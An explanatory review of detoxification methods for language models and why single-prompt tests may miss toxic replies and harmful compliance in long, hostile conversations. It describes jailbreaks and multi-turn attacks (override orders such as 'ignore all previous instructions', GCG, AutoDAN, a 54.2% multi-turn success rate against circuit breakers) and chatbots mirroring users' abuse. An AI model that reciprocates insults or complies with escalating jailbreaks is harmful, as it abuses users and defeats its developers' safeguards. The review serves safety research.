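# Why detoxified chatbots can fail in long adversarial conversations

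## What is detoxification, and what changes when the input is a conversation?

Detoxification is any method that makes a language model's output less toxic, meaning that it contains fewer insults, threats and hateful remarks. A language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to how probable it is given the text so far. It learns these probabilities from huge collections of human writing, much of it from the web, so it also learns to produce abuse. Developers counter this by training on cleaner text, rewarding polite replies or intervening while the model writes. Researchers then usually test the result by sending single messages and scoring one reply to each. But most people use language models as chatbots, which reply within a conversation.

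Suppose a chatbot suggests a spreadsheet formula that doesn't work. The user types "You're useless", and the chatbot apologises and offers a corrected formula. If the same message comes after twenty rounds of insults, suppose the chatbot replies that people who can't add up a column shouldn't complain. Only the earlier conversation differs, so a test that sends "You're useless" to a fresh chatbot will record the polite reply and miss the rude one. This example is invented, but something similar has happened. According to Desmarais (2026), in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, ChatGPT 4.0 produced insults and swear words when Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, prompted it turn by turn with real disputes.

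### How a classifier scores toxicity

Toxicity covers rude, insulting, threatening or hateful language. It is broader than hate speech, which attacks people over characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Nobody can read millions of replies, so researchers score them with a classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled by people to give new text a number from 0 to 1. The standard classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave the discussion. The service also scores insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity separately.

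To turn scores into a count of toxic replies, a researcher has to choose a threshold. At the common threshold of 0.5, a reply that scores 0.55 counts as toxic. Raising the threshold to 0.7 excludes that reply, so the model looks less toxic even though its output hasn't changed. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless replies but misses more real insults.

Researchers disagree about what a toxicity score means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read it as a probability, so that 0.8 would mean an 80% chance that the text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real stream of text. On such a dataset, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only one text in a hundred is toxic, the same score means odds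 of about 4 to 99, or roughly 4%. Scores are therefore safer for comparing models on the same test than for estimating how often users will meet abuse.

Even those comparisons need care, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without always announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts about two and a half years after their release, in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The number above the threshold fell from 21,744 to 11,676, though the text was the same. Researchers will be unable to repeat this check after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of the service.

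A more basic limitation for conversations, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, is that Perspective scores a short text by itself, with no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. If a user types a slur about a colleague and the chatbot replies "You're right, that's exactly what he is", the classifier receives only the reply, which can score low because it contains no rude word. Friendly swearing can score high because the classifier has no information showing that the speakers are joking.

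### Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability

A language model picks words partly at random, so the same message can get nine civil replies and then an insult. Gehman and colleagues therefore took 25 outputs for each prompt and summarised them with two measures that later work adopted. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's outputs, averaged over all prompts. It measures how bad the worst output tends to be. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one output reaches the threshold.

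Here is a small invented test, with three messages and four replies to each.

| Message | Scores of the four replies | Highest score | Any reply above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.62 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45 | 0.45 | No |
| C | 0.15, 0.55, 0.71, 0.83 | 0.83 | Yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.45 + 0.83) / 3, or about 0.63. Toxicity probability is 2/3, or about 0.67, because two of the three messages drew at least one toxic reply. With a threshold of 0.7, only message C would count, so toxicity probability would drop to 0.33, but expected maximum toxicity would not change.

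Neither number measures how often an individual reply is toxic. In the table, 4 of the 12 replies score above 0.5, and researchers call this share the toxic fraction. Some papers use the standard names for other quantities. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as the average score across outputs, which would be 0.35 here instead of 0.67.

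Both standard measures rise as researchers sample more replies, as *Aya Model* (2024) states. If each reply to a message has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic reply in k replies is 1 − 0.98^k, which is about 10% for five replies and 40% for 25. The same arithmetic applies when researchers grade a conversation by its worst reply, so 25 turns give the model 25 chances to produce a toxic reply, even if its behaviour never changes.

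RealToxicityPrompts reports a toxicity probability of 0.48 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on prompts that the classifier had rated non-toxic. This means that for about half of these prompts, at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Each prompt was the first half of a sentence from the web, about twelve tokens (words or parts of words) long. The model added at most twenty more tokens, and the test involved no user or conversation.

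### How a chatbot uses the conversation so far

A turn is one user message together with the model's reply to it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the reply at turn t as

r_t = M(q_t | H_(t-1))

Here M is the model, q_t is the user's new message, and H_(t-1) is the history, meaning all earlier messages and replies. The vertical bar means "given". At the first turn there is no history, so the reply depends on the first message alone. The second reply depends on the first message, the first reply and the second message. The twentieth depends on nineteen earlier exchanges as well as the new message.

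M stays the same during an ordinary conversation because chatting does not change the model's internal settings. If the twentieth reply to "You're useless" is ruder than the first, the difference must come from the history or from the random draw of words. The history includes the model's own replies, so a mildly sarcastic reply at turn 5 becomes part of the text that the model continues at turn 6 and can make another lapse more likely.

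A single-turn test gives the model one message and scores one reply. In the notation above, it measures M(q | H) only where H is empty, no matter how many different messages researchers try. Testing every longer conversation is impractical. With a hundred possible user messages, there are a hundred single-turn tests but 100^5, or ten billion, different five-turn conversations, even if the model gave only one reply to each message. Researchers therefore have to choose a few trajectories, the sequences of turns that lead to a given reply, and the result depends on which they choose. A model with a good single-turn score may still give rude replies later in a conversation, or it may stay polite throughout. A courteous history may even make it more courteous than it was at the start.

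### Toxic language, harmful compliance and text rewriting

A chatbot can be polite and still give dangerous help. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house and gets friendly, well-organised instructions, a toxicity classifier will score the reply near zero. The chatbot's failure here is harmful compliance, which means giving help that its developers trained it to refuse. An input that causes this is a jailbreak. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test goals for which a judge (a person or another model) decides that the model produced the unwanted content.

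In the reverse case, a chatbot fixes someone's code but calls them an idiot. The reply is toxic even though the request was harmless. Both failures occur together when a chatbot complies with a request for abusive text, such as a racist joke, because complying means writing toxic language.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, measured toxicity and safety separately in models that write out intermediate steps before answering, using Perspective scores for toxicity and an attack success rate on a different set of prompts for safety. They also found that developers' reports on such models mostly leave toxicity out. Research on conversations tends to leave it out too. For example, *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested three models with the same harmful goals, either stated in one message or spread over several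 turns. All three gave far more harmful replies when the goals were spread over several turns. This result is evidence about harmful compliance and shouldn't be read as a finding about insults.

Text detoxification, despite its name, is a different task again. The model has to rewrite someone else's toxic sentence in polite, fluent language while keeping its meaning. For example, "The damn printer's dead again, you morons" might become "The printer has stopped working again."

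The literature mixes rewriting toxic sentences with detoxification partly because the same data serve both. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) tried to make models' own output less toxic, and compared their training data with ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences and polite rewrites. In tests with single prompts, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ParaDetox cut its share of toxic outputs from 39.5% to 27.8%, and training it on the researchers' own pairs cut the share to 20.0%. Training on rewrites therefore helped to some extent, but more than a quarter of the ParaDetox-trained model's outputs were still toxic, so a model's skill at rewriting other people's sentences is weak evidence about what it will write itself.

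### Attackers and angry users

An attacker chooses each message to get closer to a goal, such as a forbidden answer or a screenshot of the chatbot using a slur, and the messages may be polite. An angry user wants something ordinary, like working code, and turns hostile when the chatbot doesn't provide it. Making the chatbot end every tense conversation will frustrate some attackers, but it will also leave angry users without help on harmless tasks.

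Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for phrases typical of jailbreak attempts and abuse. Jailbreak attempts, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions, clustered in the first message, while insults and threats built up as the session went on. Hostility was also more likely just after the assistant had apologised. This is consistent with users losing patience with repeated mistakes, but the correlation can't show that the apology itself did any harm.

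The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. When Zeng and colleagues had a language model check samples of the matches, it confirmed 82% of the jailbreak attempts but only 49% of the threats and 30% of the insults. A phrase list also can't catch an attacker who starts with innocent questions and escalates slowly, so the clustering at the first message is evidence mainly about direct attacks. The conversations came from a public demo and a site where people compare models, both of which draw more provocation than everyday use.

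*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test of how eight models respond to an increasingly abusive user. The task stays harmless through five turns, while the user goes from a neutral request to frustration, an insult, personal abuse and finally sustained abuse. The researchers recorded whether each model kept working, set a boundary, stepped back or ended the conversation. This differs from measuring toxic language or harmful compliance, because a model can do well on both and still abandon a user who only wanted a bug fixed.

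### How long a "long-horizon" conversation is

In published tests, "long-horizon" often means five to twenty turns. That is longer than the conversations in the corpus of Zeng and colleagues, which averaged about 1.9 turns, but short compared with a chat that someone keeps open for weeks. The abuse test by Guey and colleagues stops at turn 5. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory speech in Bangla, had models argue with each other in 3,110 dialogues of 16 turns and scored how far they escalated. If a turn is a single message from either side, each dialogue had only eight exchanges.

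Another complication is that attack studies often report how many exchanges the attacker was allowed, not how long the conversation was. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues allowed attackers at most 10 exchanges with the model in a strict setting and up to 50 in a generous one. Both totals include retries of a failed message, and the generous one also includes fresh starts. An attack that uses all 50 exchanges may therefore succeed in a conversation only a few turns long.

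## How do detoxification methods work, and what are they tested on?

Developers can make a model less toxic by changing the text it learns from, its weights (the numbers that training sets), the calculation that produces each word, or the draft it produces. Researchers have measured nearly all of these effects on single prompts. Whether an effect lasts until the twentieth turn depends partly on how the method works. An edit to the weights stays in place throughout a conversation, but earlier turns can still push the model towards abuse in ways the edit doesn't prevent.

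### The main test sets

RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 sentence openings, but recent papers often use only 1,199 of them, chosen because models tend to continue them with toxic text. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) had models add ten tokens to each of these prompts and scored the result with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. Ten tokens can reveal a swear word, but not an insult in the second sentence of a reply. The researchers also used about 1,500 English prompts from PolyglotoxicityPrompts, a multilingual collection with longer excerpts.

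ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about social groups. Many of the hateful ones include no rude words, so the test can detect when a model continues a prejudiced line of thought in clean language.

SafeEdit, which Mengru Wang and colleagues published in 2024, mostly tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Each item places a harmful question inside an attack prompt, which might order the model to ignore its rules. The main score is the defence success rate, the share of replies that a judge rates as safe. Other scores measure whether protection extends to the question without the attack prompt, other attack prompts, other questions, and new questions with new attack prompts. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an item in which the user wants strategies for discrediting a politician's position on national security. Dong and colleagues describe their method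 as detoxification, but a courteous answer to that request could still count as unsafe.

### Cleaning the training data

The most direct approach is to remove abuse from the text before the model learns from it. Deleting toxic passages would also delete whatever else they contain, so Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite them instead. Their method, HSPD (hierarchical semantic-preserving detoxification), has three steps:

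1. A language model receives a toxic passage and an instruction to rewrite it politely without changing its meaning.
2. A smaller model, which the researchers have trained on hate speech, processes the same text. At each word, the program compares the two models' predictions and lowers the scores of words that the hate-speech model favours. The more the predictions differ, the more words it suppresses and the more strongly it does so.
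3. The first model produces several versions. The program scores each one as λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s, where t is toxicity and s is similarity in meaning to the original, and keeps the version with the highest score.

The weight λ controls how much the program favors low toxicity over preserving meaning. Shao and colleagues set it to 0.5. At that setting, a version with toxicity 0.1 and similarity 0.7 scores 0.80, but one with toxicity 0.3 and similarity 0.95 scores 0.825, so the program picks the more toxic version.

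The researchers tested the rewritten text by training four existing models further on it. On ToxiGen, toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one toxic output in 25) fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL and from 0.59 to 0.16 for LLaMA2-7B. Expected maximum toxicity for GPT2-XL fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The drops for GPT2-XL in the paper's abstract are smaller because they are measured from the best competing methods' scores, 0.42 and 0.43, not from the untreated model's.

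Most of the benefit came from the hate-speech model. GPT2-XL's toxicity probability was still 0.48 with the rewriting instruction alone, and adding the hate-speech model lowered it to 0.26. The method also worked on a kind of abuse that the researchers had left out of the rewritten data, lowering the probability from 0.40 to 0.19 for statements about people with disabilities.

Detoxification also made the text blander. The share of distinct two-word sequences in GPT2-XL's output fell from 0.43 to 0.22. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its text is to another language model, rose from 7.46 to 18.42, which usually means less natural writing. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that outputs can become more like templates. Some of the fall in toxicity may therefore come from models repeating a few safe phrases.

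All four models had already been trained on ordinary web text, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave if it had never been trained on abusive text. Such a model should be hard to provoke into abuse, though it could still copy an insult that the user had just typed. If a model learned abuse first and was then trained on polite rewrites, the later training would have to outweigh the effect of a conversation history that resembles the hostile arguments in its original data.

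### Preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better than the other. In its earlier form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate model to score replies and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate scoring model in 2023 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the starting point for much of the recent work on detoxification. DPO trains the model to minimise this loss:

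L = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

- x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred (polite) reply and y_l is the rejected (toxic) reply.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y after prompt x.
- π_ref is the same probability in a frozen copy from before training, so each fraction measures how much more or less probable training has made a reply.
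- β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to bring the loss down.
- σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs.

Before training, both fractions equal 1 and their logarithms are zero. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the polite reply and halves that of the toxic one. With β at 0.1, the value inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.5), or about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can also fall when both replies become less probable, as long as the toxic reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

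DPO needs preference pairs, and hiring people to write them is expensive. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang and colleagues had each model produce its own. The model first writes continuations and marks the expressions in them that it classes as toxic. The most frequent ones form a signal list, typically of 50 words. As the model writes new text, a program checks each word against this list. When a word matches, the model judges whether the text so far is toxic. If it decides that it is, it rewrites the text and continues from the new version. The toxic original becomes y_l and the rewrite becomes y_w. The model's judgment matters because a match alone is weak evidence of toxicity. For example, two of the four models had "not" among their top five signals, because it occurs in phrases that deny people some ability.

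After training on these pairs, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's share of toxic outputs on ToxiGen fell from 33.7% to 8.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 37.1% to 13.7%. Toxicity scores for the worst outputs fell much less, with Qwen's highest score dropping from 0.968 to 0.904. A user who remembers a conversation for its worst reply would therefore benefit less than these percentages suggest.

The training and test prompts both came from ToxiGen, so these results could partly reflect familiarity with that dataset. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested the Llama model on prompts from ParaDetox, where the toxic share fell from 9.2% to 7.3%. Training on pairs from ParaDetox itself lowered the share to 6.4%, so about two thirds of that reduction had carried over from one set of single prompts to another.

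Long conversations require the model to generalize further. In all these pairs x is a single prompt, so the loss never compares a polite and a toxic reply after nineteen hostile exchanges. For the protection to last, the model would have to learn something like "answer politely, whatever came before" from single-prompt examples. Duan and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, citing a finding by Andrew Lee and colleagues that DPO leaves in place the parts of a model that promote toxic words and teaches the model to bypass them. An unusual conversation history might bring those parts back into use.

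### Changing word probabilities while the model writes

Detoxification can also leave the weights alone and adjust each choice of word. Alisa Liu and colleagues set the pattern for many later methods with DExperts in 2021. They run the main model alongside two helpers, an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. Each model gives every possible next word a score, and DExperts combines the scores before turning them into probabilities:

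P(next word) = softmax(z + a(z_plus − z_minus))

Here z is the main model's score, z_plus is the expert's, z_minus is the anti-expert's, and a sets the strength of the correction. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Suppose a reply begins "You are" and there are only three candidates for the next word. With invented scores and a = 1, the calculation looks like this:

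| Word | z | z_plus | z_minus | Corrected score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 55% | 7% |
| mistaken | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 33% | 82% |
| tired | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12% | 11% |

The helpers rate "stupid" differently, so its score drops by 2. They rate "tired" the same, so its score doesn't change and its probability hardly moves. Setting a to 2 would cut the probability of "stupid" to 0.4%, but would also magnify any mistaken difference between the helpers' ratings.

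In Shao and colleagues' tests on ToxiGen, DExperts reduced toxicity much more for some models than for others. Toxicity probability fell from 0.59 to 0.29 for Falcon-7B, but only from 0.54 to 0.48 for GPT2-XL.

Dong and colleagues wanted to avoid helper models. Their method, DSCD (detoxification with self-constrained decoding), takes the opposing predictions from inside the main model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a program can turn the state after any layer into a provisional prediction of the next word. DSCD uses four layers:

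- the toxic layer (T), where the internal states for a safe and an unsafe reply to the same query are furthest apart;
- the safety layer (S), whose predictions differ most from those of the toxic layer;
- the "hallucination" layer (H), whose predictions differ most from those of the final layer;
- the final layer (E), which normally decides the next word.

The program combines three of the predictions into q_B = q_H − q_S + q_T, which is meant to be high for toxic words. It then scores each plausible word as log(q_E / q_B), so a word scores high when the final layer gives it a high probability and its q_B is low. As printed, the formula can make q_B negative, which leaves the logarithm undefined, so a working program has to handle that case separately. A faster version fixes the toxic layer in advance, which removes the need for a safe and an unsafe reply to each query.

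On SafeEdit, DSCD raised the defence success rate by 11.8 percentage points, averaged over the five scores and four models. This result concerns harmful compliance and depends heavily on the judge. The original judge was a RoBERTa classifier, which Dong and colleagues describe as reacting to particular words without capturing what a reply means. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gain shrank from 8.4 points to 2.9 for Llama2-7b-chat and from 15.9 to 4.9 for Qwen2-7b-instruct. The researchers also combined DSCD with DINM, a method that edits the weights of one layer. On Llama2-7b-chat, RoBERTa rated 98.8% of the combined system's replies as safe, while GPT-4o rated 63.7% as safe. In a smaller test of toxic language, DSCD cut the average probability of toxic tokens by 48.7% after one sentence opening that invites a swear word.

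In a conversation, the main model and its helpers all process the history, and the correction has to offset the history's effect on the main model. In the invented example, suppose an hour of insults raises the main model's score for "stupid" from 2 to 5. If the gap between the helpers' scores is still 2, the corrected score is 3, and "stupid" becomes the most likely word again, at 59%. The method would keep working only if the gap grew as the main model's score rose. The gap could also shrink, since even the expert may give an insult a higher score after fifty others. DSCD has the same problem inside one model, because it needs the contrast between layers to keep marking toxic words after a long history.

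### Removing a toxic subspace from the weights

A language model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Some directions in the space of these vectors correspond to recognisable properties, such as profanity. A subspace consists of a few directions and all their combinations. If generating abuse depends on a small subspace, deleting that subspace from the model's weights should make the model less able to write abuse.

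Earlier researchers looked for individual toxic vectors in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the model that process each token separately. Each of these layers outputs a sum, m_1v_1 + m_2v_2 + …, where the vectors v are fixed by training and the multipliers m depend on the text. When Duan and colleagues switched off the 500 most toxic vectors, toxicity scores fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

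For example, say the toxic direction is (1, 0). If a program deletes the vector (1, 0) but leaves (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), the model can still produce (1, 0) by adding them. Setting the first number of every vector to zero prevents this, because the two remaining vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no combination of them points in the toxic direction.

Duan and colleagues do the same thing in thousands of dimensions with GLOSS (global toxic subspace suppression), which parts of their paper spell GLOSE. The method takes 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, subtracts one set of feed-forward outputs from the other in each layer, and extracts the main directions of difference. Many of these are noise, especially in the first and last layers. The program therefore looks up the words most closely associated with each direction and ranks the directions by how many of those words appear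 on a list of obscenities. It merges the highest-ranked directions into one subspace for the whole model and removes that subspace from the feed-forward weights W:

W_clean = (I − P)W

Multiplying a vector by I − P removes the part that lies in the toxic subspace and keeps the rest, because P gives that part and the identity matrix I leaves the vector unchanged. The subspace had between 5 and 14 dimensions out of several thousand.

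The next table shows average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts. Self-Examination is a useful comparison because it doesn't change the model's weights. It has the model check its output and try again if necessary.

| Model | Untreated | DPO | Self-Examination | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.243 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3-14B-base | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.242 | 0.214 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.248 | 0.245 |
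| Gemma2-9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.228 |

GLOSS cut toxicity by 43% to 54% and beat DPO on every model, with a quarter as many training pairs. Its lead over Self-Examination was small, and it did slightly worse on Qwen3-8B-base. In a control experiment, removing a random subspace of the same size left toxicity about the same, which supports the idea that the chosen directions matter. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, covers models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights. Later tests go up to 14 billion, so GLOSS's effect on much larger models is unknown.

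Duan and colleagues also tested GLOSS on three Qwen3 models against GCG and AutoDAN, automated attacks that search for a version of a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Toxicity stayed low. Both attacks alter a single prompt, and the experiment involved no dialogue, so it tested resistance to unusual wording but not to attacks that build up over several turns. It also measured only toxic language, not compliance with harmful requests.

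Chatting doesn't change the weights, so the edit is still fully in place at turn 20. But GLOSS edits only feed-forward layers. Attention layers, which carry information forward from earlier tokens, could still bring a user's insult from the history into the reply. The edit would also work in a long quarrel only if the same toxic directions matter there. GLOSS finds those directions using pairs of isolated sentences and a list of obscenities, and a contemptuous reply without obscenities might depend on other directions.

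### Activation steering and circuit breakers

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it writes:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the state, d is a direction such as toxicity, and α sets the size and sign of the push. A negative α pushes away from toxicity. Duan and colleagues used the formula in reverse to check that layers share toxic directions. They averaged the internal states for 1,000 harmless sentences and added a toxic direction from a middle layer. The words most closely associated with the states became swear words in both the first and the last layer. This supports the idea that a single vector can influence the whole model, but the experiment didn't test detoxified replies.

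LM-Steer, a related steering method, transforms the vectors that represent output words. When Shao and colleagues tested it on ToxiGen, it lowered toxicity probability from 0.59 to 0.39 for Falcon-7B but only from 0.79 to 0.75 for OPT-6.7B.

Steering moves every state by the same amount, whereas a projection removes the toxic component whatever its size. If a state's toxic component is 3 and steering subtracts 2, a component of 1 remains. If a hostile history raises the component to 6, subtracting 2 leaves 4. Stronger steering would remove more of it but might distort replies to friendly users. Steering could therefore still work in long conversations if hostility raises the toxic component only moderately, or if the program adjusts α during the conversation.

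Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, aim at harmful compliance. Fine-tuning changes the model so that its internal states during a harmful reply no longer point where they used to. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, give the "rerouting" loss as

L = ReLU(cos_sim(R_old, R_new))

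R_old is the internal state of the original, frozen model as it processes a harmful reply, and R_new is the state of the model being trained as it processes the same text. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At the start the two states are identical and the loss is 1. Turning the new state by 60 degrees halves the loss. At 90 degrees the loss reaches zero, and turning further doesn't lower it. A second loss keeps the states for harmless text close to their original values. Without it, the model could lower the first loss by disrupting its states for all text.

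Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of single-turn attacks not used in training to 3.8%. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues tried automated attacks over several turns, 54.2% of attempts succeeded. The fine-tuning acts on internal states that resemble those in its harmful examples. It can protect a long conversation only if a harmful reply at turn 10 produces much the same internal state as a harmful reply to a blunt request.

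### Asking the model to criticise its own draft

Models are often better at recognising toxic text than at avoiding it. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify statements from ToxiGen, it caught all of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones, yet 39.5% of its own continuations were toxic. Having a model check its draft can make use of this difference.

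In the version of Self-Examination that Duan and colleagues tested, the model rates its own output and regenerates it up to three times if the rating is above 0.5. If the text is still toxic, the model gives no answer. This keeps the toxicity score low but doesn't help an angry user who wants working code. A simpler method, Self-Reminder, puts an instruction to behave responsibly before the prompt. It lowered Qwen3-8B-base's average toxicity from 0.452 to 0.343, while Self-Examination lowered it to 0.243.

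*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated self-correction within one conversation. Zephyr-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and then received a general request to improve its answer in each of ten rounds, with all earlier drafts and requests kept in the history. Toxicity fell and then levelled off, on average within six rounds. This is a rare test of detoxification over many turns, but the user was cooperative throughout.

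In a further experiment, the researchers put immoral instructions into rounds 2, 5 and 8 and tracked how closely the model's internal states matched a toxic direction. The states became much more toxic as soon as an immoral instruction appeared, even after rounds of moral ones. Because the experiment measured internal states, we can't tell from it how rude the written replies became.

Self-criticism works late in a hostile chat only if the model judges its draft reply by the standard it would use in a fresh conversation. Showing it only the draft would keep the earlier messages from affecting its judgement, but it could then miss toxicity that depends on context, such as a polite "You're right" in answer to a slur. The model could catch such replies if it saw the whole conversation, but its judgement would then be exposed to the same hostile messages as the draft.

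### Test conditions compared

The next table sets out how researchers tested each method. DExperts, DPO and Self-Examination appear with the conditions under which later researchers ran them.

| Method | Models | Chat models? | Test material | What the test measured | More than one turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSPD and DExperts (Shao and colleagues) | GPT2-XL, LLaMA2-7B, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B | No | ToxiGen | Toxic language | No |
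| Self-reflective detoxification (Zhang and colleagues) | Three Llama 3 models, Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | ToxiGen, ParaDetox | Toxic language | No |
| GLOSS, DPO and Self-Examination (Duan and colleagues) | Six models with 4 to 14 billion weights | No | RealToxicityPrompts, PolyglotoxicityPrompts; for GLOSS also GCG and AutoDAN | Toxic language | No |
| DSCD (Dong and colleagues) | Two Llama2-7b chat models, Qwen2-7b-instruct, Mistral-7b-v0.1 | All except Mistral | SafeEdit and other sets of harmful requests | Mainly harmful compliance | No |
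| Activation steering (Duan and colleagues) | GPT-2 Medium, Qwen3-0.6B-Base | No | Harmless sentences | Words associated with internal states | No |
| Circuit breakers (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Yes | Ten harmful goals | Harmful compliance | Yes |
| Repeated self-correction (Liu and colleagues) | Zephyr-7B | Yes | RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic language | Yes, ten cooperative rounds |

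A "yes" under chat models means that the models were built for dialogue, but the test may not have resembled a chat. Zhang and colleagues had such models continue statements from ToxiGen, and no user insulted the model or answered what it wrote. The other tests of toxic language in single prompts used base models, which continue text and haven't had the training that turns a model into an assistant. That training might make a model more resistant to abuse or more inclined to go along with the user's tone, so these results can't establish how a chatbot would behave.

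The two papers also report different measures of toxicity. GLOSS's 0.253 for Qwen3-8B-base is an average toxicity score for ten-token continuations. HSPD's 0.18 for GPT2-XL is a toxicity probability based on 25 longer outputs per prompt. Because the models and prompts differ too, HSPD's lower number doesn't show that it is the better method.

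## What did earlier chatbots show about toxic replies in dialogue?

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after releasing it, because Twitter users had provoked it into posting racist and sexist messages. Between 2019 and 2023, several research groups studied how people provoke chatbots into offensive replies and how to prevent this. Their chatbots had between 90 million and 2.7 billion weights, far fewer than today's, and newer models replaced them years ago, so the toxicity rates below are no guide to current chatbots. All the studies measured offensive language, not compliance with harmful requests.

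### Messages that are offensive only in context

In one 2019 conversation, a speaker mentions working at a gas station. The other speaker tells them they need to follow their dream of not working at one. The reply contains no rude words and is insulting only in context.

The example comes from Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, who wanted a classifier that people couldn't easily trick. They worked in a loop:

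1. Build: train a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.
2. Break: pay people to write offensive messages that the classifier labels as safe.
3. Fix: train a new classifier on those messages as well, then go back to step 2.

Participants could score up to five points per round. Their average fell from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third, so the classifier was getting harder to trick. The researchers then showed people part of a friendly conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. The average rose to 2.89, even though the classifier had received another round of training. People could now use the earlier messages to imply an insult instead of stating it.

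This produced 3,000 offensive messages, which the researchers used to train and test classifiers with and without the earlier conversation as input. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are offensive with the share of offensive messages that the classifier catches, and is 100 for a perfect classifier.

| Classifier | F1 with the conversation | F1 without it |
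|---|---|---|
| BERT, with the last message marked off from the rest | 66.4 | 59.0 |
| BERT, without the marking | 60.5 | 56.8 |
| fastText | 23.6 | 37.1 |

BERT, a language model from Google, interprets each word in relation to the words around it and did better when given the conversation. The much simpler fastText did worse because it averages the vectors of all the words it receives. An eight-word insult after 72 words of small talk makes up only a tenth of that average.

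BERT scored 59.0 without seeing the conversation, which is odd if the messages were offensive only in context. It may have partly learned to tell the messages apart by style, because the offensive ones came from people trying to trick a classifier and the safe ones came from an existing collection of friendly chats. People wrote every message in the test, so the test measured how well a classifier detects insults, not how a chatbot behaves.

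### Provoking a chatbot for seven turns

The same laboratory, Facebook AI Research, next had people talk to chatbots and try to make them say something offensive. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) collected 5,784 such conversations. Most had 14 messages, seven from each side, and the paper counts each message as a turn.

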